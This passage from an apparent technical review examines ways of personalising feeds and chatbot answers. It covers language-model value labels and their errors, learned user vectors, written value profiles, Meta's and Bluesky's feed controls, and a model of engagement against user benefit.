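The personalised labels match a person's own ratings 66% better than another person's ratings do, and 28% better than the average of the other raters' ratings. But about three-quarters of the improvement over the original GPT-4o came from the extra training, which gives everyone the same labels. A platform could start improving its labels with that training, without asking users anything.

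The personal step may also help new users less than the table suggests. Epstein and colleagues tested it on new posts, but only with participants whose ratings of other posts had been used to train the random forests. The questions also leave out six values, including power, respect and humility. People disagreed most about humility and caring, and the personal step changed the labels for humility more than those for any other value.

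### What readers bring to a post

Readers' own values partly explain the disagreement. How strongly people held a value predicted how likely they were to see it in a post for eight of the 19 values: power, wealth, achievement, independent thoughts, independent actions, novelty, personal security and societal security. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their own values onto what they read. If so, shared labels create a problem for ranking, because the users most likely to raise the achievement slider also have an unusual sense of which posts are about achievement.

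Republicans were also more likely than other raters to see pleasure, independent thoughts, independent actions, novelty, humility and connection to nature. Personalisation improved the labels more for Republicans and for men, which suggests that shared labels may serve some groups less well than others. Age made almost no difference.

### Values that models confuse

Models also make mistakes that have little to do with differences between readers. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 short Russian texts, asking for the main value in each from Schwartz's original list of ten. The models matched the reference answer 68.3% of the time, and their top three choices included it 89.2% of the time. Human annotators matched it 78.1% of the time, and the best model 85.9%.

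About half of the errors were between neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle, roughly twice the share expected if the wrong answers had been shuffled at random. Many of these errors went mainly in one direction. The models labelled 29.5% of texts about universalism (equality, tolerance and nature) as benevolence (care for people close to oneself), but only 2.9% of benevolence texts as universalism. They also tended to mistake tradition for obedience to rules, and protection for a wish to dominate. However, they confused novelty and pleasure in both directions.

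The models made very different errors. One labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, while the best model made few such errors. Changing the model behind a feed could therefore change what a slider does, even if the user never moves it. Taken together, the errors of all the models overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0.

These results may not carry over fully to the feeds on X. The models received only the names of the values, and definitions like those in the feed prompts might prevent some of the confusion. But Chetvergov and colleagues kept only texts that two other models had labelled identically, so ordinary posts are probably harder to label.

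### Cultural and political slant

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may overrepresent values more prominent in Western cultures, because popular models tend to reflect those values. They add that this is hard to check without an objectively correct set of labels.

The evidence on political slant comes mostly from labels for ideology and stance, not for Schwartz's values. *Media Bias Detector* (2025) found that a model's explanations for its political labels drew on associations from its training data as well as on the article. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2025), a model labelled a video about a bill to block Trump from office as liberal, but changed the label to conservative when given the source, Newsmax. The second label was correct, and naming the source generally improved accuracy. Leaving out the author, as Jahanbakhsh and colleagues do, removes a useful clue,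 but it also keeps the author's reputation from affecting the label.

The direction of the slant is hard to predict. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three models and found that some avoided harmful labels while others overused them, and that all three softened strong political judgements towards neutral. Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, found that, compared with human labels, models without extra training exaggerated how much an article's tone towards a topic affected its perceived ideology. Extra training often reduced the exaggeration. A designer would have to test the particular model and values in use.

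### How one labelling error reaches every feed

Suppose a labeller makes the universalism error on a post demanding equal access to hospitals, scoring it 2 for equality and 4 for caring when it should score 6 and 0. For a user who has raised only equality, the post falls below a milder post that scores 3 for equality. For a user who has raised only caring, it rises above a post about visiting a grandmother that scores 3 for caring. Its ranking doesn't change for a user who has raised both equally, because its total is 6 either way.

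The same thing happens with every similar post, for every user who relies on those labels. Mistakes by many independent raters would partly cancel out, but a single labeller repeats its own. Users can correct some errors by changing their weights. If the labels for tradition are always half as high as they should be, doubling the weight on tradition relative to the others fixes the ranking. But if a labeller recognised tradition in posts about Christmas and missed it in posts about Eid, no setting of the tradition slider would bring up the posts about Eid. Personalised labels would only partly help, because each random forest generally relies most on the shared model's label for the value it predicts.

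A platform also cannot find these errors by checking its feeds with the same labeller. Value alignment, or how closely the values in a user's recommendations match their profile, would look just as high if the labels were wrong in the same way throughout. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues measured a rise in all 19 values after re-ranking, but they used GPT-4o's own labels to measure it. Their recognition experiments are a more independent check, and they think differences in how people perceive values probably explain some of the cases where users failed to recognise their own feeds. *Two Wrongs, No Right* recommends comparing a model with a sample of trusted human labels before using it, and measuring errors separately for each category, since a good overall average can hide large errors in one category.

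## User vectors learned from choices

A system can learn a vector for each user from that person's choices, without the list of named values and the label for every post that value weights require. Recommenders have long done this with embeddings, and chatbot developers have recently adapted the method to tailor answers to individuals. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) traces its version to collaborative ranking, which uses a few comparisons by one person and many by others to predict how that person would order a whole catalogue. Researchers have tested these recent designs mainly on chatbot answers, and sometimes on summaries, generated images or simulated robots, so the accuracy figures from these tests don't apply directly to recommended posts, films or products.

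### How pooling cancels opposite tastes

Chatbot developers usually show people pairs of answers and ask which they prefer. They then train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r, meant to be higher for answers people like more. The Bradley–Terry model connects scores to choices:

probability that someone prefers a to b = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. A score difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73% and 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Because it pools everyone's choices, it treats disagreement between people as noise.

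Suppose 100 people compare a detailed answer with a short one, and 50 always choose the detailed answer while the other 50 always choose the short one. If d is the detailed answer's score minus the short one's, the log of the probability of all 100 choices is 50 log σ(d) + 50 log σ(−d). Its slope, 50 − 100σ(d), is zero only when σ(d) = 0.5, so the best-fitting d is 0. The model rates the two answers as equally good, although every person has a clear preference. If 70 people preferred the detailed answer, d would be about 0.85, and the model would rank that answer first for everyone, including the 30 who always choose the short one.

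A good overall score can hide this failure. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) made a set of chatbot answers about pets for two types of simulated user. The two types agreed on the best and worst animals but disagreed about the two in between. A pooled model predicted 94.9% of choices overall, but only 63.3% on the pairs where the two types disagreed.

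### One vector per user

The personalised form replaces the single score with a user vector and a list of item features:

probability that user u prefers a to b = σ(zᵤ · (φ(a) − φ(b)))

Here, φ(a) is a list of numbers, called features, that a neural network computes from the content of item a. The user vector zᵤ has one number for each feature. The dot denotes the dot product, the same operation that combines value weights with value labels, and σ is the logistic function.

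Suppose article a has features (2, 1) and article b has features (1, 3), so the difference is (1, −2). The dot product of Ana's vector, (1.5, 0.25), and this difference is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, which gives a 73% chance that she prefers a. Ben has the opposite vector, (−1.5, −0.25), so his result is −1, which gives a 27% chance. A model that pooled their choices could learn only the average, 50%. To rank a longer list for Ana, the system sorts items by the dot product of her vector and their features.

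A designer could use Schwartz's 19 value labels as the features and fit only the user vector zᵤ to the user's choices, which would give a readable weight for each value. The designs below instead learn the features and the user vectors together, so the features are whatever best predicts the choices.

Adding a new user takes less data than training a separate model for each person, because the system can keep the features fixed and estimate only the new user's vector. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that separate models needed about 25 times as much data from each user to perform equally well.

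### Inferring the vector from a few comparisons

Variational preference learning, the method of Poddar and colleagues, uses two networks shared by all users and a vector specific to each user. The first network, an encoder, takes a few of one user's comparisons and produces a range of plausible vectors for that user, which is wide when the comparisons leave much uncertain. The second network scores an item using a vector from that range, and it can combine the two in more complicated ways than a dot product. A new chatbot user would answer two to eight questions, and the encoder would produce the vector without further training.

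In one test, simulated users judged chatbot answers either by helpfulness or by honesty, and the researchers removed pairs of answers on which both types agreed. The method correctly predicted 74.8% of choices, while a pooled model predicted 49.8%, about chance. With four types of user, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. Real people are unlikely to fall into two or four types, so these results are better evidence that pooling fails than that the method would work well for a real population.

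### Mixing shared prototypes

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) uses an older idea from psychology, the ideal point. Each user has an ideal point in the space of features and prefers items closer to it. All users share the features and a small set of prototype points, and each user's ideal point is an average of the prototypes, weighted differently for each user. A new user can start with the average of existing users' weights. The model then learns the user's own weights from their comparisons between items, and it needs more comparisons when there are more prototypes.

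An ideal point can represent some tastes that a weighted sum cannot, such as wanting posts that combine caring with achievement. If a user's ideal point is (3, 3), a post labeled (3, 3) is at distance 0, while posts labeled (6, 0) or (0, 6) are at a distance of about 4.2, so the mixed post ranks first.

Chen and colleagues tested one version on generated images with added colour filters, using simulated groups that preferred different filters. It predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a single model. But on real people's judgements of Reddit post summaries, five prototypes scored 59.7% and one scored 59.3%. Personal vectors can add little when people all apply the same criteria, and Chen and colleagues suggest that common preference datasets contain little disagreement because raters had to follow strict instructions. In one image dataset, different people who judged the same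 pair agreed 94% of the time.

### Low-rank reward models

Low-rank reward models use the formula for Ana and Ben. "Low-rank" means that a few features are enough to reconstruct a large table of every user's score for every item. In LoRe, all users share a set of basic scoring functions, and each user has their own proportions for mixing them. The proportions cannot be negative, so two users with opposite tastes need different scoring functions. For a new user, the system keeps the functions fixed and fits only the proportions.

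Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and 21 language models. With about four examples from each new user, LoRe predicted 71.0% of their choices between chatbot answers, compared with 61.0% for a pooled model. The gain was smaller on real raters' choices between summaries of Reddit posts, even though LoRe had 50 examples from each new user. LoRe predicted 66.7% of new users' choices, and the pooled model predicted 64.3%.

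Shenfeld and colleagues' system chooses questions for each new user one at a time. After each reply, it asks the user to compare the two chatbot responses for which their choice is hardest to predict. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. In a study, 28 volunteers each judged 30 pairs of responses. The first 15 judgements set the volunteer's vector. Each of the other 15 pairs contained GPT-4o's usual response and a version personalised with the vector. Volunteers preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The shared features came from simulated users, so data from real users might produce better ones.

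Many different vectors may fit a user's first four or even 15 choices almost equally well. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier low-rank methods for storing a single best guess per user with no measure of uncertainty. A feed that treated that guess as certain could narrow what a new user sees after a few accidental clicks.

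### Sparse experts that people can read

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, tried to make the learned parts readable. Their reward model has several small scoring functions, called experts, and a router that sets how much each expert counts for a given question. In ordinary models of this kind, the router weights the experts almost evenly, and they end up behaving much alike. The researchers added three training penalties that push the router to use few experts per question but all of them across many questions, and push the experts to give different scores from one another.

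In a test with four known subject areas, 84.8% of the questions that most strongly activated an expert came from that expert's main area, compared with 60.8% for an ordinary model. This specialization lowered accuracy in predicting general preferences by two to three percentage points, and by about one point on a larger real-world dataset.

All users share the experts, and personalisation adjusts only the router. Fifty examples of a new preference raised accuracy by 25.8 points to 72.1%, while the same procedure with ordinary experts gained 9.6 points. But the targets were single qualities of chatbot answers, such as humour or scientific rigour, so each "user" had simpler preferences than a real person. On another dataset, organised by user, the gain was only 2.5 points, although the ordinary model got slightly worse.

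### Whether the gains survive other tests

Other researchers' tests are less favourable. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on real people's choices between chatbot answers, using only pairs on which language models disagreed. A single shared model beat both variational preference learning and PAL, though the shared model had more training data.

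Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built a harder test from 2,830 questions, each from a different user, about the arts, lifestyle and society. A language model wrote two answers to each question, one that met the user's personal criteria and one that avoided meeting them. Human raters scored both kinds of answer highly for general quality, but gave the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the criteria and the second about 1.5.

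The table shows the percentage of choices between chatbot answers that each method predicted correctly. Guessing would give 50%. The figures for Personalized RewardBench are averages over its three subject areas.

| Test | One shared model | Variational preference learning | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, new users (Bose and colleagues) | 61.0 | 58.2 | 59.0 |
| PRISM, contested pairs (Ryan and colleagues) | 64.3 | 58.2 | 54.2 |
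| Personalized RewardBench, 8-billion-parameter model (Ma and colleagues) | 59.2 | 64.2 | 49.9 |
| Personalized RewardBench, 3-billion-parameter model (Ma and colleagues) | 70.4 | 54.9 | 58.6 |

The methods rank differently depending on the size of the underlying language model, so the table doesn't show that any of them is generally best. LoRe's ten-point lead on PRISM comes from its developers' own comparison, and neither Ryan and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues tested it.

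Personalized RewardBench is also a poor test of vectors learned from choices, because it has only one question per user and so no earlier choices to fit a vector to. Ma and colleagues trained the methods on other people's chatbot data and changed PAL to predict a user's weights from text about that user. The benchmark is more useful for measuring how much personal information could help. The best general model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 75.9% in its best subject area with no information about the user, because some personal criteria, such as advising someone to talk to their supervisor, overlap with ordinary good sense. Given the user's actual criteria, the same model scored between 97.8% and 99.1%. The criteria therefore added more than 20 points, and none of the learned vectors came close to that gain.

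### When users differ enough to learn from

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) describes mathematically when models with shared features and personal vectors can learn individual preferences. The condition is that users' vectors together cover every direction in the feature space that could change which item is best for someone.

Suppose items have two features and every user's vector is a multiple of (1, 0). Nobody's choices depend on the second feature, so the system could have that feature wrong for every item without any sign of it in the data. If some users then turn out to care slightly about it, the system may rank the wrong item first for them. Adding more users with the same taste or the opposite taste, (−1, 0), would not help, but adding one user with the vector (0, 1) would. A platform with sharply divided users can therefore still lack the diversity it needs if all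 their vectors lie on the same line.

Kang measures performance by regret, the total quality lost by choosing something other than each user's best item. If the diversity condition holds, a simple learning method keeps total regret below a fixed limit, however long it runs. Otherwise, total regret for any method in a broad class can grow without limit, at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions. In Kang's simulation with ten varied users, most mistakes came early, which is consistent with a fixed limit on regret.

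The proof assumes a fixed set of users, choices that follow the formula, and a clear gap between each user's best and second-best options. Kang writes about chatbot answers, but the mathematics doesn't depend on the items being text, so the result could also apply to a recommender that meets these assumptions and keeps showing a varied selection. Real feeds would often break the assumptions, because new people join and two posts may be almost equally good for someone.

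A platform with a feed may have thousands of clicks from a regular user, so learning from four examples matters mainly for newcomers. However, clicks are harder to interpret than direct comparisons, because a user who skipped the next post may have disliked it or may never have scrolled that far.

### Whether the vector represents values

A vector can predict a user's choices well without representing their values. Suppose someone keeps choosing posts about religious festivals, and most of these posts are short, have large photographs and were shared by a cousin. The vector may encode that the user cares about tradition, likes photographs, prefers short posts or opens whatever the cousin shares. All four would predict mostly the same choices until the user saw a different kind of post, such as a long festival post without pictures. Ryan and colleagues raise the same problem for chatbots,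 since a choice between two answers doesn't show whether the user cared about the content or its presentation.

Researchers who examined what the learned parts encode mostly found style and topic. Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name each feature from the answers that scored highest and lowest on it, and the names included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". They had built their simulated users from traits of this kind, so the result shows that the method can recover preferences that are in the data, but it doesn't show that real people's preferences are only about style. Wang and colleagues used real preference data, and their readable experts specialised in tasks and topics such as competition mathematics, summaries and requests for personal advice, none of which is a value in Schwartz's sense.

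Single dimensions also shouldn't be interpreted on their own because, as Shenfeld and colleagues point out, many combinations of features and user vectors give exactly the same predictions. Ana's vector was (1.5, 0.25), which seems to show that the first feature matters six times as much to her as the second. If we replace the two features with their sum and their difference, the gap between the articles changes from (1, −2) to (−1, 3), and Ana's vector becomes (0.875, 0.625). The total is still −0.875 + 1.875 = 1, and every other prediction also stays the same, but her two numbers are now nearly equal. Restrictions such as LoRe's non-negative proportions reduce this freedom, but the remaining dimensions are still unnamed.

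Better evidence that a vector represents values would have to come from outside the choices used to learn it. Researchers could check whether the vector predicts a person's answers to Schwartz's questionnaire. Since values are supposed to hold across situations, they could also learn a vector from someone's choices of news and see whether it predicts their choices of films. Or they could test whether it predicts people's choices between posts that have the same topic, length and tone but different values. The experiments on these recommenders instead measured how well a vector predicts more choices of the same kind, which a vector of habits could do just as well.

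Users can't directly correct a learned vector. Someone who read dozens of posts about illness while a parent was in hospital may want fewer of them afterwards. They could change a setting if the recommender used value weights or a topic filter, but with a learned vector they can only make different choices and wait for it to update. They also can't check whether the update affected anything else. Yet other people may be able to work out private traits from the same vector.

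Sparse experts partly solve this problem. When Wang and colleagues gave full weight to the expert linked to a quality such as clarity, they corrected more than 60% of the model's wrong predictions about that quality. A developer could turn such experts into labelled controls, but the labels would be summaries written by a language model and would fit the experts only loosely. Ryan and colleagues instead had a language model describe each user's preferences in words, which they consider far easier to interpret than a large array of numbers.

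## Written profiles and plain-language feed controls

The simplest way to rank a feed with a written profile is to have a language model use the profile to rate how much the person would want to see each post, one post at a time, and then sort the feed by those ratings. Someone whose parent has come home from hospital can add "fewer posts about illness now" to the profile, but couldn't make that correction to a learned vector. Someone can also ask for posts that combine caring with achievement, but not posts with only one of the two, a ranking that no setting of two value weights would produce.

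A written profile is useful for ranking only if it contains enough about the person to predict their judgements. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to measure this.

### Compressing ratings into a paragraph

The system has two language models. The encoder takes some of a person's past ratings and writes a description of the values that would explain them. The decoder gets the description and a new item, but not the past ratings, and estimates the probability of each rating the person might choose.

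Sorensen and colleagues trained only the decoder. The encoder, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in the main tests, followed written instructions. If they had trained the two together, the encoder might have learned to convey information in odd wording that helped the decoder but meant nothing to people.

The ratings came from six datasets covering political opinions, hate speech, toxic language, moral judgements and choices between chatbot answers. In one example, the decoder predicted whether a person would call choosing not to get a vaccine moral or immoral. It gave a 94% chance of "immoral" when the person's profile put the collective good above individual needs, and a 92% chance of "moral" when the profile stressed individual liberty.

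To measure the information in a profile, the researchers trained one decoder with profiles and another without, then compared their errors on people neither had seen. The error for one rating is −log p, where p is the probability the decoder gave to the rating the person actually chose. Then

information in the profile = average error without it − average error with it

They calculated the same figure for a decoder given the past ratings directly. Dividing the profile's figure by this one gives the share of usable information that the profile keeps. Suppose the decoder gives the correct rating a probability of 0.50 with no information about the person, 0.64 with their past ratings and 0.60 with their profile. The errors are the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, which are 0.693, 0.446 and 0.511. The ratings reduce the error by 0.247 and the profile reduces it by 0.182, so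 the profile keeps 74% of the usable information.

The real profiles kept over 70% of what the ratings reveal on each of the four larger datasets. As the example shows, a decoder can keep most of this and still predict rather poorly. In one of the four datasets, each "rater" was a single value, right or duty, which is probably easier to sum up in a sentence than a person is.

Profiles predicted ratings better than a full set of demographic details in four of the five datasets that had them. The exception was a survey of American opinions, where political affiliation was highly predictive. Profiles and demographics together generally did best, so the profiles lacked some information that the demographics contained.

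A separate test suggests that some of these profiles are less personal than they look. Sorensen and colleagues chose a few profiles from 100 candidates and assigned each person the one that best predicted their ratings. In the opinion survey and the toxicity dataset, eight shared profiles worked about as well as one per person, and two kept 51% and 60% of the usable information, respectively. Shared profiles lost much more for hate speech and moral judgements. In the opinion survey, the people assigned to one profile were almost all conservatives, although the encoder had no demographic data. This is one reason to treat written profiles as sensitive.

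### Where the paragraph comes from

A single summary of someone's ratings may contain plausible but wrong explanations. SynthesizeMe, the method of Ryan and colleagues, tests its explanations before using them. A language model looks at a user's past choices between chatbot answers, guesses which answer the user preferred and explains why. The system discards explanations that came with wrong guesses. It does this for ten random subsets of the choices and keeps the explanations that best predict other choices it has set aside. The model then writes a persona from these explanations, and the system adds a few especially informative past choices to the prompt as examples.

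At best, this prompt was 4.4 percentage points more accurate than its strongest rival, a running list of notes about the user, but the persona was not always the part that helped. With the largest model on one dataset, accuracy was 56.7% without personalisation, 53.7% with the persona alone, 62.0% with the examples alone and 62.0% with both. A smaller model gained more from the persona alone, rising from 53.7% to 59.2% with persona-writing instructions that the researchers had refined on the large model. The margins of error are about four points either way. Sorensen and colleagues also found that predictions were more accurate with raw examples than with the profiles made from them.

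Both methods assume that people already have settled preferences for a model to summarise. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) argue that people often form their preferences only when they think through a new situation, and they built a dialogue to help them do this. The user looks at a few varied examples of a simulated agent's behaviour and explains whether each is, say, respectful. A language model suggests which features the user seems to be relying on, and some they haven't mentioned. The user replies and can revise earlier answers. The system then asks about the case it is least sure of. The language model uses the whole conversation as the user's profile when it judges new cases.

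Blair and colleagues tested this on 30 people from one Canadian university. In the first study, 21 people judged whether an agent picking apples in a small grid world treated its neighbours respectfully. The system predicted their judgements with 68% accuracy (counting respectful and disrespectful cases equally), compared with 59% for a version that collected explained examples without the reflective conversation. In the second, nine people judged dilemmas involving a self-driving car, and the accuracies were 65% and 53%. This 12-point gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 27.

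The dialogue was most useful where people disagreed. Participants used 12 different features to judge respect, and only one pair used the same set. A small neural network trained on 30 of a person's judgements reached 59%, well below the dialogue, which needed only four examples. In the driving dilemmas, where people agreed more, the same kind of network reached 79% and easily beat the dialogue.

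The model's suggestions also led several participants to change their definition of respect. They may have reached a more considered definition or just adopted the one the model suggested. Participants judged the test cases after the conversation, so part of the gain could come from applying criteria they had just discussed. The dialogue took 16 to 18 minutes on average, which is too long for someone opening an app, but perhaps not for someone setting up a feed they will use for years.

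A questionnaire offers a more standardised starting point. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) used 959 Americans' answers to Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire and chose 152 profiles that differed widely. They compared each person's score for a value with that person's own average, then turned the result into a phrase ranging from "Strongly prioritizes" to "Much lower priority". The text covered all 19 values and included definitions.

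They then tested how well a chatbot's advice reflected these priorities, using invented dilemmas in which values conflict. They compared the full text with a shorter one limited to values relevant to the question. A language model rated each value's relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the system multiplied that rating by the user's score for the value. The shorter text included the two values with the highest results and up to two relevant values that the user ranked below their own average. The table shows the average correlation between a user's priorities and GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the values expressed in the advice.

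| Information about the user | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| All 19 values | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Only values relevant to the question | 0.37 | 0.35 |

More text about the user therefore gave worse results than a short, relevant selection. A weighted sum selects the relevant values automatically, because a label of 0 removes a value from the total however much the user cares about it. A system that uses written profiles must either rely on the language model to ignore what doesn't apply or add a selection step like this one.

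Human readers noticed only a small difference between ordinary and personalised advice, rating the presence of the chosen values at 4.44 and 4.62 respectively on a scale from 1 to 6. The method also worked least well for people whose top values were in the self-enhancement group, such as power or wealth. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that models tend to give caring, cautious answers by default. If the same bias affects how models score posts, a user who writes "I want to get rich" would get a feed that matches their values less closely than one who writes "I want to help people".

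### What platforms accept

The main commercial controls come from Meta and mostly cover topics. Your Algorithm on Facebook lists the interests that the system has inferred from a user's activity. Users can add or remove topics, and since October 2026 they can also type what they want into a chatbot prompt, according to *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026). When someone marks a post as "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask a follow-up question, which they can answer in their own words.

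Instagram and Threads had the feature first, according to 24matins' *L’algorithme de Facebook va désormais écouter vos consignes* (2026). On Instagram it covers Reels, the app's short videos. Particle.news' *Meta Introduces Instagram 'Your Algorithm' in U.S. as Facebook Adopts Instagram-Style Redesign* reports that users can confirm, remove or add interests, including custom topics. It also describes Dear Algo as a command that Meta was developing for Threads. RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users* adds that people can look at sample videos for each topic. These samples help users check how the system has interpreted a word.

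The Threads version is also called Your Algorithm. One reason for such controls is that people feel less in charge of what they see as software gets better at predicting what they want, according to *Your Algorithm*, a Civic Tech Field Guide directory entry that links to a post by Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri.

Meta has published little about how much a request counts. Its *User Control* page says its recommenders take "Interested" and "Not interested" responses into account, but gives no weights. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, last updated before the October launch, describes several models working together, with input signals that change often. Postoria's *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026), a guide for marketers, notes that language models interpret written feedback alongside viewing and engagement data, and that Meta's announcement gave no formula for combining them.

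In a later post, Meta's engineers specified that a newly added interest gets extra weight for a limited period, according to *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026). This suits a new hobby, which will soon generate clicks of its own, better than a lasting value. A user who wants more content about tradition but rarely clicks on it may see the effect fade.

These descriptions don't show that Meta stores a user's values. A user can presumably type "people who look after their neighbours", but the system may turn this into an interest in volunteering. It may then show charity galas and influencers filming their own good deeds, which match the topic but aren't what the user asked for.

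Bluesky is testing an app, Attie, that is closer to a written profile. It builds a feed from the user's prompts and their activity across the web, according to MediaCat's *Bluesky trials agentic social app*. Users can describe any kind of feed, so they could include their values in a prompt, although the app isn't designed around values.

MySky, the independent Bluesky feed from Stray and DiResta, uses sliders instead of text, and its settings panel follows the stages of the recommender. The first group of sliders controls where candidate posts come from. In a screenshot that DiResta and Kramer published, 30% of candidates came from accounts the user follows, 20% from posts those accounts liked, 25% from authors and topics the user had liked before, and 25% from popular posts. Raising one share lowers the others. These sliders give users control over the candidate pool, which re-rankers such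 as Alexandria cannot change.

A second group of settings controls the ranking, with weights for how engaging and how constructive a post is, and a separate slider for politics. MySky can also penalise repeated authors and topics. "Constructive" works like a value label with a weight that the user controls, but it describes a quality of public discussion, not a personal motive such as achievement or tradition. MySky had more than 60,000 daily users by September 2026, which shows that a feed with visible settings can attract a sizeable audience, but not how many users change the settings.

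### What a readable profile can hide

A written profile is useful mainly because its owner can read it and see roughly what it will do. Sorensen and colleagues tested this by giving a language model two profiles and two sets of predicted ratings, and asking it to match them. It matched them correctly in 80% to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. The result is encouraging, but the researchers had picked the profiles that led to the most different predictions, and people might find the task harder than a model does.

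Written profiles are also portable, unlike learned user vectors, which work only with the features they were trained on. Ryan and colleagues had one model write prompts about users and another use them to predict those users' choices. GPT-4o-mini could personalise its predictions even when a much smaller model had written the prompts. The prompts included past choices as well as a persona, so a user who took only the persona to a new service might lose much of the benefit.

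However, a readable profile can still contain little information about its user. Some users in Ryan and colleagues' data had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot. GPT-4o-mini judged that the best personas strongly matched their own user's statement 56% of the time, but they also matched a random other person's statement 46% to 47% of the time, so many were probably generic. When the researchers grouped another set of personas by theme, 93 fell under analytical depth and only eight under social and environmental concerns, so most of the text was about style.

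A vague profile also leaves gaps that the language model may fill with stereotypes. Suppose a user writes "tradition matters to me", meaning folk music and her grandmother's recipes. A model might associate tradition with religion and conservative politics, and move posts about both up her feed. She can't see the assumptions the model added to her sentence. Sorensen and colleagues raise a related problem with how the encoder writes a profile. Several different values can explain the same ratings, and the encoder may pick just one. A user who reads the profile can reject a wrong explanation, but may accept it if it is flattering.

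### The cost of reading every post for every user

Once a model has labelled a post for values, the system can reuse those labels to rank the post for any number of users with simple arithmetic. With written profiles, the model has to read each post again for each user. Suppose a million users each have 500 candidate posts, drawn from a pool of 10 million. Labelling the pool takes 10 million readings, while scoring every candidate against its user's profile takes 500 million. Blair and colleagues warn of a similar problem in training AI agents, where repeated calls to a language model can become too expensive.

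Designers can reduce the computation required in at least two ways. They could assign users to a few shared profiles. Scoring the pool against eight profiles would take 80 million readings, although Sorensen and colleagues' results suggest that shared profiles work well only for some kinds of judgement. Alternatively, a language model could read each user's paragraph once and convert it into value weights for an ordinary ranker to apply. This takes much less computation, but it loses the conditions and exceptions that made text attractive.

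### Whether an edit does what the user meant

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that users could correct a profile that a model has inferred, but their experiments did not test such edits. These corrections may not always work. In Ryan and colleagues' tests with the largest model, the gain came from the past choices in the prompt. If a ranker relies on both text and examples, a user who rewrites only the text may be changing the less influential part. On a platform like Facebook, a written request also competes with everything the user later watches and clicks.

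Hutchinson and Particle.news both report Meta's assurance that recommendations update in real time, which is a claim about speed rather than accuracy. To test accuracy, a platform could change one sentence in a profile, keep the posts and the user's history fixed, and compare the two rankings. If someone adds "less about celebrities' houses", posts about celebrities' houses should rank lower. The order of the remaining posts should barely change, with a Kendall's tau close to 1. A much lower value would mean that the sentence had also reordered things the user never mentioned. The platform would then have to ask users whether the new feed is what they meant, because a language model that misreads "tradition" when ranking posts could misread it the same way when checking them.

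## When stated values and behaviour disagree

Suppose Maya tells her video app that she wants fewer celebrity videos. That evening the app shows her one, and she watches it to the end, then watches two more. The app now has one request and three views that contradict it. What it should show her next depends on how much the request and the views each reveal about what she values, and on how its designers chose to combine them.

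### How more engagement can mean less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a recommender to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loves chips and wants more, or hopes the host will put the bowl somewhere else.

Their model gives each user two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and the model treats this self's preferences as the user's real ones. The impulsive self reacts to one item at a time. If an item tempts it, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave.

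While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth v to it on average. Each item also costs W, the benefit the user would have got from doing something else. The reflective self stays interested after each item with probability q, and an item tempts the impulsive self with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. On average, if the user opens the app at all:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

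net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the reflective self wanted. The second covers the items the user watches after that, which add no benefit but each subtract W. The table shows the results for v = 1.6 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 items | 3 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 items | 4.8 |
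| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 items | 0 |

Both changes lengthen the session from five items to eight. One makes the user better off and the other removes all the benefit, but a platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart.

If p rises above 0.75, visits do the user more harm than good and the reflective self stops opening the app. The longest session the platform can achieve by changing moreishness alone is therefore eight items. The main result is that if a platform can change only how moreish its content is, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net benefit. Engagement would rise steadily until the user suddenly quit. In a second version, more moreish content is also more enjoyable. Some moreishness can then be good for the user, but maximum engagement still leaves no net benefit.

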